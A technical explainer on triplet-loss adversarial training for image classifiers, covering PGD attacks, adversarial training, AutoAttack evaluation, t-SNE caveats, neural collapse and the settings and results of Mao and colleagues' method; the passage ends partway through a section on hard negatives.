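# Triplet-loss training as a defence against adversarial examples in image classification

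## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the triplet loss

Triplet-loss adversarial training trains an image classifier so that small, deliberately computed changes to a picture are less likely to change the classifier's answer. It combines two older techniques. Adversarial training trains the classifier on images altered in this way. The triplet loss, which comes from research on nearest-neighbour classification and face recognition, trains a network to compute vectors that are close together for images of the same class and farther apart for images of different classes. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) combined the two, and other groups followed with their own versions. The main question about all of these methods is how much the triplet loss adds to adversarial training alone.

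### Adversarial images and how attackers find them

An image classifier computes a score for each class from an image's pixel values and predicts the class with the highest score. To make an adversarial image, an attacker starts with a natural image (an unmodified picture from the dataset) that the classifier labels correctly. The attacker then changes the pixel values slightly until another class scores highest. The true class is the one the picture belongs to, and the false class is the one the classifier wrongly assigns.

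Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example by three conditions. The classifier's top class for the changed image must differ from the true class, the changed image must lie within a distance ε (the perturbation limit) of the natural one, and every pixel value must be legal. Without the perturbation limit, the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could swap in a picture of something else.

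The usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), so the attacker may alter every pixel as long as no value changes by more than ε. A common limit for the CIFAR-10 dataset is 8/255. Colour intensities run from 0 to 255, so a red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. A change of 8 is about 3% of the full range, and people generally don't notice it.

Three datasets recur in this literature: MNIST, with 70,000 grey 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits; CIFAR-10, with pictures in ten classes such as deer, bird and truck; and Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes. The limit on how much an attacker may change each pixel, ε, differs between them. On MNIST it is customarily 0.3 of the full range, almost ten times the CIFAR-10 limit. Sensible values of ε do not exceed half the range. Above that, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards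 Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could get right.

To find a good change, an attacker with full access to the network (a "white-box" attacker) can use the same gradients that training uses. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats one update:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

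Here L is the classifier's loss, which is low when the network gives the true class y a high probability, and θ stands for the network's weights. For each pixel value, the gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so every value moves by the same step size η. The projection Π then resets any value that has left the allowed range to the nearest value inside it.

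On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, starting from a random point inside the limit. If the random start moves the red value of 100 to 103 and the gradient is positive at every step, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection brings back to 108, where it stays. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single large step instead of many small ones.

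The loss that PGD maximises has many local maxima, so PGD could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different places, but their final loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. In later tests, single PGD runs have been less reliable than the conjecture would suggest.

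### Adversarial training

Adversarial training (AT) puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ, |δ| ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the allowed change δ to a given image x that raises the loss most. The trainer handles the outer minimisation by choosing the weights that give the lowest average of these worst-case losses over images x with labels y. If the worst-case loss were close to zero for every image, no allowed attack could succeed.

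The trainer takes a batch of natural images, runs PGD on each against the current weights, and updates the weights on the resulting adversarial images. Each batch needs new adversarial images because an attack computed against earlier weights may no longer fool the network. Danskin's theorem partly justifies attacking first and updating afterwards, because it implies that for a smooth loss, the gradient at the worst-case image gives a valid direction for lowering the min-max objective. Real networks aren't smooth in the required sense and PGD only approximates the worst case, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

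Each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so adversarial training with seven steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. The network also has to be big enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on natural images. Their wide CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The benefit is higher robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit.

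### Embeddings and the triplet loss

The second-to-last layer of a deep network outputs a vector h(x), the embedding of the image x. The last layer is linear and computes a score wₖ · h(x) + bₖ for each class k, where wₖ is a weight vector and bₖ is an offset. A softmax function then turns these scores, also known as logits, into probabilities. Because the scores are linear in the embedding, the boundary between any two classes is flat in embedding space. An attack succeeds when it moves the embedding across one of these boundaries.

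The ordinary classification loss constrains embeddings only through those scores. It contains no term for the distance between two images of the same class, or between an attacked image and its nearest neighbours. The triplet loss acts on such distances directly. It takes three images, an anchor a, a positive p of the same class and a negative n of a different class, and charges

[D(a, p) − D(a, n) + α]₊

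where D is a distance between embeddings and [z]₊ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The loss reaches zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is by at least the margin α.

The three-point form dates back to 2005 and a much simpler kind of classifier. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new input by majority vote among the k closest training examples, so its accuracy depends on the distance measure. Weinberger, Blitzer and Saul, in *Distance Metric Learning for Large Margin Nearest Neighbor Classification*, learned a linear transformation of the inputs to make these votes correct. One term of their loss pulls each input a towards k chosen neighbours of its own class. The other adds a penalty of [1 + D(a, p) − D(a, n)]₊ whenever an input n of another class is less than one unit farther from a than a chosen neighbour p. Weinberger and Saul (2009), in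 a longer paper with the same title, explain that they pull only on chosen neighbours because the vote can be correct without the whole class forming one tight cluster, and forcing it into one is far harder.

Ten years later, Google's face-recognition system FaceNet replaced the linear transformation with a deep network. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) credits the earlier method as the basis of its loss, but keeps only the triplet term, uses squared Euclidean distance between embeddings of length one, and sets α to 0.2. It also argues for triplets over pairs on similar grounds, saying that a loss on pairs tends to squeeze all photographs of one person onto a single point, while a triplet loss lets them spread out as long as other people stay farther away. The paper does not test the two losses against each other.

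What a triplet contributes to training depends on where its negative lies. With a margin of 0.2 and a positive at distance 0.5 from the anchor, the three cases look like this:

| Triplet | Position of the negative | D(a, n) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | nearer than the positive | 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Semi-hard | farther than the positive, but within the margin | 0.6 | 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1 |
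| Easy | beyond the margin | 0.9 | 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.2 < 0, so 0 |

An easy triplet has zero loss and zero gradient, so the network learns nothing from it. Most triplets are easy. On MNIST, Weinberger and colleagues counted 3.3 billion constraints of this kind, and only 243,596 were active, fewer than one in 13,000. Picking triplets at random would waste nearly all the computation, so people who use the loss spend much of their effort choosing negatives.

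Schroff and colleagues found that always choosing the hardest negative can make the network collapse early in training, giving every image the same embedding. Collapsing lowers the loss on hard triplets, because a hard triplet has a loss above α, whereas a network that maps all images to one point has a loss of exactly α on every triplet. They instead picked semi-hard negatives from large batches of around 1,800 faces. Mao and colleagues use "semi-hard" differently, for the nearest negative in the batch, which may well be a hard one by the definition above.

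### Two methods that compare pairs

Papers on triplet-loss defences often use the same two baselines, both of which compare a natural image with its adversarial copy, without a third image.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced adversarial logit pairing (ALP). ALP trains on a mixture of natural and adversarial images and adds a penalty, with weight λ, on the squared distance between the scores for an image and those for its attacked copy. The reasoning is that plain adversarial training gives both images the same label but provides no signal that the copy is closer to its original than to any other image of that class.

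TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, minimises

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the network's output and x′ ranges over the images within the perturbation limit. The first term rewards accuracy on natural images and the second penalises disagreement between the two outputs, so the attack used in training looks for the copy that disagrees most with the original, whatever the label. The weight 1/λ sets the exchange rate: on CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 cut natural accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72% while robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64%.

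ALP also shows why defences should be tested with many attack steps. Kannan and colleagues had reported 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the ImageNet model released with the code. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 sharply reduced its accuracy, and using up to 1,000 steps reduced it to 0.6%. ALP had made the loss surface bumpier, so the attack needed more steps to succeed. Kannan and colleagues accepted the finding for the released model but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

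### AutoAttack

An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. If PGD fails on an image, there may be no adversarial image within the allowed perturbation, or PGD may have missed it. Running more steps doesn't always settle which. Croce and Hein trace many misses to the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no direction to move in. This confidence doesn't indicate robustness, because multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 can stall the attack without changing any of the network's answers.

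Their answer, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss is PGD with a step size that starts large and halves whenever progress stalls, after which the search resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted Auto-PGD runs the same search towards each of nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss built from ratios of score differences, which rescaling the scores does not affect.
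- FAB, which Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, introduced, uses gradients to approximate the class boundary as flat and looks for the smallest change that crosses it, with no step size to tune.
- Square Attack, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, uses no gradients at all: it changes the colours in randomly placed squares and keeps a change only if the true class's lead over the others shrinks.

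The attacks fail for different reasons, so a defence that stops one will often fail against another. On one defence in the AutoAttack trials, FAB did not fool the network on any image, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, because they succeeded on partly different images. Fixed settings also prevent a defence's developers from choosing, even by accident, a step size that makes their model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 models without random components, and the gap was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack designed specifically against it.

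## How an attack moves an image's embedding

Mao and colleagues got the idea of adding a triplet loss to adversarial training from a set of plots. They attacked CIFAR-10 test images, computed the embeddings of the attacked images, and plotted them with t-SNE, an algorithm that places high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay together. They did this for an undefended model (trained only on natural images) and for models trained with AT and ALP.

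One plot shows 1,000 adversarial images whose true class is "deer", coloured by false class, with 500 natural deer in grey. In the undefended model, the attacked deer split into widely separated groups by false class. In AT and ALP, the groups are closer together but still distinguishable. Mao and colleagues argue that attacked deer should be hard to distinguish from natural ones in a robust model. Plots for the other nine classes look much the same.

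Another plot shows attacked images of trucks that the models mistook for birds, along with 200 natural images of each class. For the undefended model, all the attacked trucks lie in the middle of the birds. With AT and ALP, some lie apart from the birds, but most are still inside the bird cluster. Mao and colleagues drew two aims from these plots, and a triplet loss has one term for each. An adversarial image's embedding should be closer to natural images of its true class and farther from natural images of the false class.

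### What t-SNE preserves and distorts

To judge how much the plots establish, it helps to know how t-SNE makes them. For each point i, it turns the distances to all other points into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / 2σᵢ²)

The algorithm sets the width σᵢ separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, often 30 or 50. It then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j), and moves the points around the plane to make their similarities there, which are proportional to 1/(1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²), match the original ones as closely as it can.

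Theorists have proved that if the data form round, well-separated clusters, a t-SNE plot will show separate clusters, but the plot doesn't preserve how well separated they were. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged, because the constant cancels in the fraction above. Suppose a point has one neighbour at distance 1 and another at distance 3. Adding 100 to the squared distances, 1 and 9, makes the distances 10.05 and 10.44. The first neighbour is still closer, but the second is now only 4% farther away, and t-SNE draws the same picture. The wide gaps between groups of attacked deer are therefore poor evidence of wide gaps in the embedding space. Comparing gaps between the undefended and AT plots is no more reliable, because t-SNE fits each plot separately.

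Outliers are a bigger problem for the claim about the middle of the false class. t-SNE assigns every point about the same number of neighbours, even a point far from all the others, so it draws that point near some of them. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large dataset no finished plot can separate one point from the rest by much more than 3.3 times the diameter of the rest. In their experiments the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 diameters. On a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with everything else, while principal component analysis, a linear projection, kept most of them apart. An attacked truck plotted in the middle of the birds could therefore lie well outside the bird cluster in the embedding space, provided birds were still its nearest neighbours. For the same reason, a point at the edge of a plotted cluster need not be farther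 out in the embedding space than a point at its centre.

Some of this loss occurs in any flat picture. Li and Mossel (2026) prove in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that if many points are scattered at random over a high-dimensional sphere, any map into a bounded part of the plane puts nearly every point close to some other point that was originally far from it. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the deer and truck plots, because a trained classifier's embeddings are much more clustered than random points on a sphere, but it does show that no plotting algorithm can avoid the problem in general.

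If a network's embedding has only two numbers, it can be plotted without compression. Zhong and Deng (2019) did this on MNIST in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*. They took one test image per class and plotted attacked versions of it as the perturbation limit rose from 0 to 76/255. With their own triplet term in the training loss, the attacked versions stayed in the region of the true class. However, a network with a two-number embedding may behave differently from one whose embedding has hundreds.

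### What misclassification requires

One NeurIPS reviewer of Mao and colleagues' paper found the shift towards the false class not at all surprising, since the attacker optimises for it. The reviewer added that several earlier papers had used t-SNE on adversarial images in a similar way.

The objection is right about part of the observation. A successful attack has to move the embedding across the flat boundary (a hyperplane) between the true class and the false class, but not all the way to where natural images of the false class lie. For example, in a classifier with two classes, no offsets, w_true = (1, 0) and w_false = (0, 1), the true class's score is the first coordinate of the embedding and the false class's score is the second. If a natural image has the embedding (3, 1) and natural images of the false class cluster around (1, 3), the point on the boundary nearest to the image's embedding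 is (2, 2), where the scores tie.

| Embedding | True-class score | False-class score | Cross-entropy loss | Distance to (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), before the attack | 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 2.83 |
| (1.9, 2.1), just past the boundary | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| (1, 3), centre of the false class | 1 | 3 | 2.13 | 0 |
| (5, 6), far from both classes | 5 | 6 | 1.31 | 5.00 |

The classifier gets the last three wrong. At (1.9, 2.1) the embedding has barely crossed the boundary, and at (5, 6) it is farther from the false class's centre than it was before the attack. An embedding has to cross the boundary to be misclassified, and the reviewer is right that this part needs no experiment. The claim that the embedding lands in the middle of the false class is separate, and could have turned out to be wrong.

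PGD keeps raising the loss until its steps run out, even after the embedding crosses the boundary. With two classes, the loss grows with the false class's lead, so (1, 3) is a better result for the attacker than (1.9, 2.1). The loss doesn't reward stopping at the centre, though, and at (0, 4) it reaches 4.02. With ten classes, the attacker can also raise the loss by lowering the true class's score, without steering towards any one false class. Where the embedding ends up depends on which embeddings the attacker can reach within the perturbation limit, and that has to be measured on real networks.

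### Attacks that aim at an embedding

An attacker who wants to know which embeddings are reachable can aim at one directly. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start from a source image and a "guide" image of another class, and look for the image I that minimises

|φ(I) − φ(guide)|², with no pixel value more than δ away from the source

where φ gives the activations of a chosen layer. The class labels play no part in this. With δ at 10/255 and the second-to-last layer of Caffenet, an ImageNet classifier, the attack on average removed 88% of the distance between source and guide. In 100 random pairs, the network never gave the altered image the source's class, and in 95 it gave the guide's class.

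In 71% of cases, the altered image also had the same three nearest neighbours in the embedding space as the guide. So on this network, a change that people hardly notice can put an image deep inside another class. Training may not be the cause, since the attack brought images about as close to the guide in a version of Caffenet with random orthonormal weights.

Sabour and colleagues compared these images with images from an ordinary label attack, which searches for the smallest change that yields a chosen wrong label. Images from the label attack were not close to their nearest neighbours, and a Gaussian model fitted around the nearest neighbour described them badly. As with the points (1.9, 2.1) and (5, 6), the real network assigned the wrong label, but the embeddings were not among those of natural images of the false class. PGD uses the full change it is allowed instead of looking for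 the smallest one, so it may well move embeddings further into the false class's region than this label attack did.

*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) uses the same squared distance but accepts any vector as the target, not only the embedding of a natural image. However, on low-resolution images, including some from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Sabour and colleagues had to raise δ until traces of the guide became visible. The ImageNet results therefore show that an attacker can steer embeddings a long way in some networks, but are weaker evidence about the CIFAR-10 models in the t-SNE plots.

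### Distances without a plot

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, measured the shift in the full space. They made ten adversarial versions of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, aimed at the ten classes to which the models gave the lowest probability, and took activations from the last convolutional layer of three networks. They divided the adversarial images' mean distance to natural images of the true class by the mean distance within that class, similar to Mao and colleagues' later true-class ratio r′. They also divided the adversarial images' mean distance to the target class by the mean distance between the two classes. An image that hadn't moved would score about 1 on both ratios.

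| Network | Distance to true class ÷ distance within it | Distance to target class ÷ distance between the classes | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.817 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 | 0.847 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 | 0.926 |

The embeddings moved away from the true class and towards the target, but a ratio of 0.73 doesn't show that they arrived, because natural images of the target class would also score below 1. Dong and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class's natural training images and checked how probable each validation image was under the distribution for its predicted class. The AUC in the last column is the chance that a random natural image looks more typical of its predicted class than a random adversarial one, with 0.5 for guessing. With AUCs of 0.817 to 0.926, most adversarial images were atypical of their predicted class, which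 counts against a literal reading of "the middle of the false class". These were targeted attacks on a different layer and dataset, so the result doesn't refute the truck plot, but it does show that an image can move a long way towards a class and remain an outlier there.

Dong and colleagues then retrained the networks on adversarial images with a penalty on the distance between an image's activations and those of its attacked copy. The ratio for the true class fell to 0.98 or 0.99, and the ratio for the target class rose to between 0.87 and 0.92. They seem to have measured these ratios on the same adversarial images as before, generated using the networks' old weights. A new attack on the retrained networks might have moved the activations farther.

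### Neural collapse under attack

The most detailed account of where attacks move embeddings covers networks trained far past the point where they classify every training image correctly. The embeddings in these networks settle into an arrangement called neural collapse. The embeddings of all training images in a class move closer to the class's mean embedding. The class means are equally far from the overall mean, and the angle between any two, measured from the overall mean, is as large as it can be for all pairs at once, about 96 degrees for ten classes. Each weight vector of the last layer lines up with its class's mean, so the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

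In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs (passes through the training set). They then attacked the training images with ten-step PGD at 8/255, which reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of similar size barely disturbed the arrangement of the embeddings. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by true class, they found no structure. When they grouped them by the class the network mistook them for, each group's mean embedding pointed in almost the same direction as the mean for unattacked images of that class. They describe the embeddings as having "leaped" from one cluster to another.

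Su and colleagues also answer an objection like the reviewer's. PGD maximises the loss on the true label, so it should push the embedding away from the true class's weight vector. It was not clear in advance whether the embedding would then line up with the weight vector of one particular wrong class, but the experiments show that it does. The match is only in direction, because the means of the attacked groups had unequal lengths and individual images stayed scattered around them, even when Su and colleagues sent each class to a fixed target class to keep the groups the same size. An attacked image's embedding is therefore better described as near the false class's direction than at that class's centre. There is also a gap between this result and the t-SNE plots, because the plots show test images and neural collapse does not hold on test data.

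An attack moves an image's embedding mainly in the later layers of the network. In the early layers of undefended networks, attacked and natural images were about equally collapsed, and a classifier that picked the nearest class mean in an early layer still classified roughly 40% of attacked images correctly. However, the attack targeted the network's final output, and one aimed at the early-layer classifier would probably reduce that accuracy.

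Under adversarial training, however, the embeddings of natural and attacked images collapsed to the same class means once the networks classified all attacked training images correctly, though those of the attacked images were more spread out. Tight clusters did not guarantee robustness. The undefended networks had tightly collapsed natural embeddings and no robustness, while networks trained with TRADES were robust although their embeddings were about ten times less collapsed than under adversarial training. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on active learning, cites these findings as a reason to test robustness separately from the compactness of natural embeddings. The findings also mean that a triplet loss computed on natural images alone could tighten every class without making the network any harder to attack.

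## Triplet loss adversarial training, step by step

Triplet loss adversarial training (TLA), the method of Mao and colleagues, keeps the loop of ordinary adversarial training and adds a triplet loss whose anchor is an adversarial image. On CIFAR-10, one training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 50 natural images, and for each one a random image of the same class to serve as the positive.
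2. Run PGD on the 50 images against the current weights, raising the cross-entropy loss only. The resulting adversarial images are the anchors.
3. Draw a pool of 500 more natural images and compute their embeddings. For each anchor, take as the negative the nearest pool image from a different class.
4. Run the anchors, positives and negatives through the network and add up the losses.
5. Update the weights to lower the total.

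Each triplet contains only one adversarial image, because PGD takes a lot of computation. The positives and negatives are natural images, but Mao and colleagues add uniform random noise to them, within the same limit as the attack. They also tried a variant with a natural anchor and an adversarial positive.

The attack in step 2 does not use the triplet loss. Mao and colleagues left it out for efficiency, since PGD would also need the embeddings of a positive and a negative, and the nearest negative can change whenever the anchor moves. TLA is therefore a min-max method only for the cross-entropy loss. PGD searches for the image within the perturbation limit that has the highest cross-entropy loss, and another image within the limit may well have a higher triplet loss.

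### The loss

For one triplet, the total loss is

L = L_ce(x′, y) + λ₁ · [D(x′, p) − D(x′, n) + α]₊ + λ₂ · (‖h(x′)‖ + ‖h(p)‖ + ‖h(n)‖)

where x′ is the adversarial anchor, y its true class, p the positive, n the negative, and ‖h‖ the length of an embedding. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, the second is the triplet loss with weight λ₁, and the third penalises long embeddings with weight λ₂. Cross-entropy applies only to the adversarial images. Natural images affect the weights through the other two terms, and no term directly rewards classifying them correctly.

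The distance depends on the angle between two embeddings:

D(u, v) = 1 − |h(u) · h(v)| / (‖h(u)‖ ‖h(v)‖)

The fraction is the absolute value of the cosine. Embeddings that point the same way are at distance 0, and perpendicular ones are at distance 1. Beyond 90 degrees the distance shrinks again, so opposite vectors are also at distance 0, whereas without the absolute value they would be at distance 2. A negative pointing almost directly away from the anchor would therefore count as a very hard one, and the triplet loss would push it back towards a right angle.

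This oddity probably had little effect in practice. The MNIST network has a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero, just before the last layer. No coordinate of the embedding can be negative, so no two embeddings are more than 90 degrees apart. The residual networks that Mao and colleagues used for the other datasets usually have a rectifier near the end too.

Since the distance ignores length, the triplet loss does not stop embeddings from growing. The third term penalises their length, but only weakly. With λ₂ at 0.001, three embeddings of length 10 add 0.03 to the loss.

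Mao and colleagues apply the triplet loss to the second-to-last layer partly because only a linear layer and a softmax follow it, which limits how much a small change in the embedding can affect the output. If the embedding moves by Δh, the gap between the scores of classes j and k changes by (wⱼ − wₖ) · Δh, where wⱼ is the last layer's weight vector for class j. This change is at most ‖wⱼ − wₖ‖ ‖Δh‖. The argument only partly applies to an angular distance, because two embeddings can point in the same direction and still have very different lengths. However, if the last layer has no bias terms, changing only an embedding's length multiplies all its scores by the same positive factor and leaves the predicted class unchanged.

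They also expect this layer to preserve more information than the scores do, because it is much wider. It has 640 values on CIFAR-10 and 1,024 on MNIST, compared with ten scores on each. One NeurIPS reviewer of Mao and colleagues' paper thought the triplet loss was applied to the output layer and asked whether this left a gap between the method and the t-SNE plots. In the published version, the loss and the plots both use the second-to-last layer.

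TLA adds no computation after training. The network has the same layers as one trained with AT and classifies an image in a single forward pass, without positives, negatives or a pool.

### A worked example

Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates and length one. The positive is at (1, 0), the negative is at (0.6, 0.8), and the attack has moved the anchor to (0.8, 0.6). For vectors of length one, the cosine is the dot product, so

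D(x′, p) = 1 − (0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0) = 0.20

D(x′, n) = 1 − (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.04

The negative is nearer to the anchor than the positive is, which makes this a hard triplet. With the CIFAR-10 margin of 0.03, the triplet loss is 0.20 − 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.19. Multiplied by the weight λ₁ = 2, it contributes 0.38 to the total loss.

Now suppose training moves the anchor to (0.96, 0.28). The two distances swap, the bracket becomes 0.04 − 0.20 + 0.03 = −0.13, and the loss is zero. A real update changes the network's weights, so it would also move the positive and the negative.

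The anchor doesn't have to move that far. Measured from the positive, the negative is at 53 degrees and the attacked anchor starts at 37. The loss reaches zero when the anchor gets to about 25 degrees, slightly past the halfway point. The triplet loss thus stops pulling on an attacked image once it is a little closer to the positive than to the negative, even if it is still some way from the natural images of its class.

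The angle that a margin of 0.03 represents also depends on how far apart the anchor and the positive are. If they point the same way, the negative must be at least 14 degrees from the anchor. If they are 60 degrees apart, the negative must be only about 2 degrees farther from the anchor than the positive is. FaceNet's margin of 0.2, which applies to squared Euclidean distances between unit-length embeddings, would be 0.1 on TLA's scale.

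### Settings for the three datasets

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | LeNet variant | Wide residual network | ResNet-50 |
| Perturbation limit ε | 0.3 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| PGD steps in training | 40 | 7 | 7 |
| Triplet weight λ₁ | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Norm weight λ₂ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Margin α | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Pool size | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Triplet terms per anchor | 1 | 2 | 2 |
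| Batch size | 50 | 50 | 20 |

When an anchor has two triplet terms, both terms use the same negative but different positives. Mao and colleagues report that adding the second term improved performance.

The training schedules also differ by dataset. On MNIST, Mao and colleagues trained for 200 epochs. They repeated the training five times, saw little variation, and evaluated a run with middling performance. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 55,000 iterations, which took about a day and a half on one GPU. On Tiny ImageNet, they started from a finished AT model and trained it further with the triplet loss, so the TLA model had more total training than the AT model they compared it with.

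### Choosing the negative

In the worked example, a negative at (0, 1) would be at distance 0.40 from the attacked anchor. The bracket would be 0.20 − 0.40 + 0.03, which is below zero, so the triplet would be easy. But the anchor would be as badly placed as before, because an image of another class would still be much closer to it than the positive is. Mao and colleagues expect this to happen often with random negatives. Images of the false class vary a lot, so a random one tends to be far from the boundary, while the adversarial image is usually close to it.

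Finding the nearest negative in the whole training set would be far too slow, because the network would have to recompute every embedding as its weights changed. The search therefore uses a pool of 500 images, and a larger pool gives harder negatives. If the pool is a random sample of CIFAR-10's training set, about 450 of its images are from other classes, and the nearest of these is on average about the hundredth-nearest of the 45,000 such images in the full set.

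On Tiny ImageNet, the pool may be too small to contain the most relevant negatives. The dataset has 200 classes, so a random pool of 50 images has only about a 22% chance of including any image from the particular class that the network confuses with the anchor's.

Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with five pool sizes. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under 20-step PGD with a single random start, and the average ranks come from the same calculation as above.

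| Pool size | Average rank of the negative | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random negative) | 22,500 | 81.02% | 49.94% | 1.8 |
| 250 | 200 | 86.38% | 50.71% | 2.3 |
| 500 | 100 | 88.32% | 50.46% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 86.71% | 51.22% | 3.6 |
| 2,000 | 25 | 87.45% | 50.20% | 6.0 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that robustness peaks at a pool size of 500 to 1,000 and that very hard negatives reduce it. The evidence for a peak is weak. The model in their main results has the same stated pool size as the 500 model in this table, but its accuracy under the same attack is 51.59% rather than 50.46%, and its natural accuracy is 86.21% rather than 88.32%. The 1.13-point difference in robust accuracy is larger than the whole spread between sizes 250 and 2,000. The best size also depends on the attack. It was 500 for two of the five attacks they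 tried and 1,000 for the other three.

Using any of the larger pools instead of a random negative makes a clearer difference. In this table, natural accuracy rises by at least five points and robust accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points.

The main TLA model's advantage over the random-negative model grows under a stronger attack. When Mao and colleagues ran the 20-step attack from 20 random starting points per image, the random-negative model's accuracy fell from 49.94% to 45.55%, barely above the 45.21% of plain AT. The main TLA model's accuracy fell only from 51.59% to 50.03%. The single-start attack had therefore made the random-negative model look much more robust than it was. The pool-size table has no results with restarts, so accuracy at the other sizes could drop similarly under the stronger attack.

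On the other two datasets, random negatives did almost as well as selected ones. With 20 restarts, the random-negative model scored 96.73% on MNIST and TLA scored 96.79%. On Tiny ImageNet the scores were 19.81% and 20.47%. This may be partly because both datasets had pools of only 50. MNIST also left little room for improvement.

The time spent finding negatives grows roughly in proportion to the pool size, because the network has to compute an embedding for every image in the pool. Over 55,000 iterations, a pool of 500 adds about 14 hours to a run that would otherwise take about 28. With a pool of 2,000, the run would take almost four days. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of Mao and colleagues' paper asked how batch size affects sensitivity and speed of convergence. The published table gives the time per iteration, but not how many iterations each model needed to converge.

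### Hard negatives and embedding collapse

Mao and colleagues avoid the hardest negatives because these slow convergence. Schroff and colleagues had also warned that mislabelled and poor-quality photographs would dominate a search for the hardest examples, but the most serious risk is the collapse they found early in training.

Collapse lowers the loss on hard triplets, but how training gets there is not obvious, because the loss pushes negatives away. In *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020) identify two causes of collapse when embeddings are compared by cosine similarity.

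The first cause is geometric. A gradient step moves the negative's embedding from n to n − βa, where a is the anchor's embedding and β is a small number. Rescaling then returns it to length one. With β = 0.1, a negative perpendicular to the anchor turns by 5.7 degrees. One that is 16 degrees away, as in the worked example, turns by 1.8 degrees, and one that is 2 degrees away turns by only 0.2. When the two vectors are nearly parallel, almost all of the step shortens the negative, and the rescaling undoes that. As a result, the negatives closest to the anchor, which training should move the most, move the least. TLA's distance already divides by length, but it has a similar weakness because the gradient of a cosine is proportional to the sine of the angle, which is close to zero when the angle is small.

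The second cause is that all images share the same weights. An update that moves one embedding tends to move nearby ones in the same direction, so pulling the anchor towards the positive can drag a nearby negative along with it. Xuan and colleagues call this entanglement and model it as follows:

total change in S_an = ΔS_an + p · S_ap · S_an · ΔS_ap

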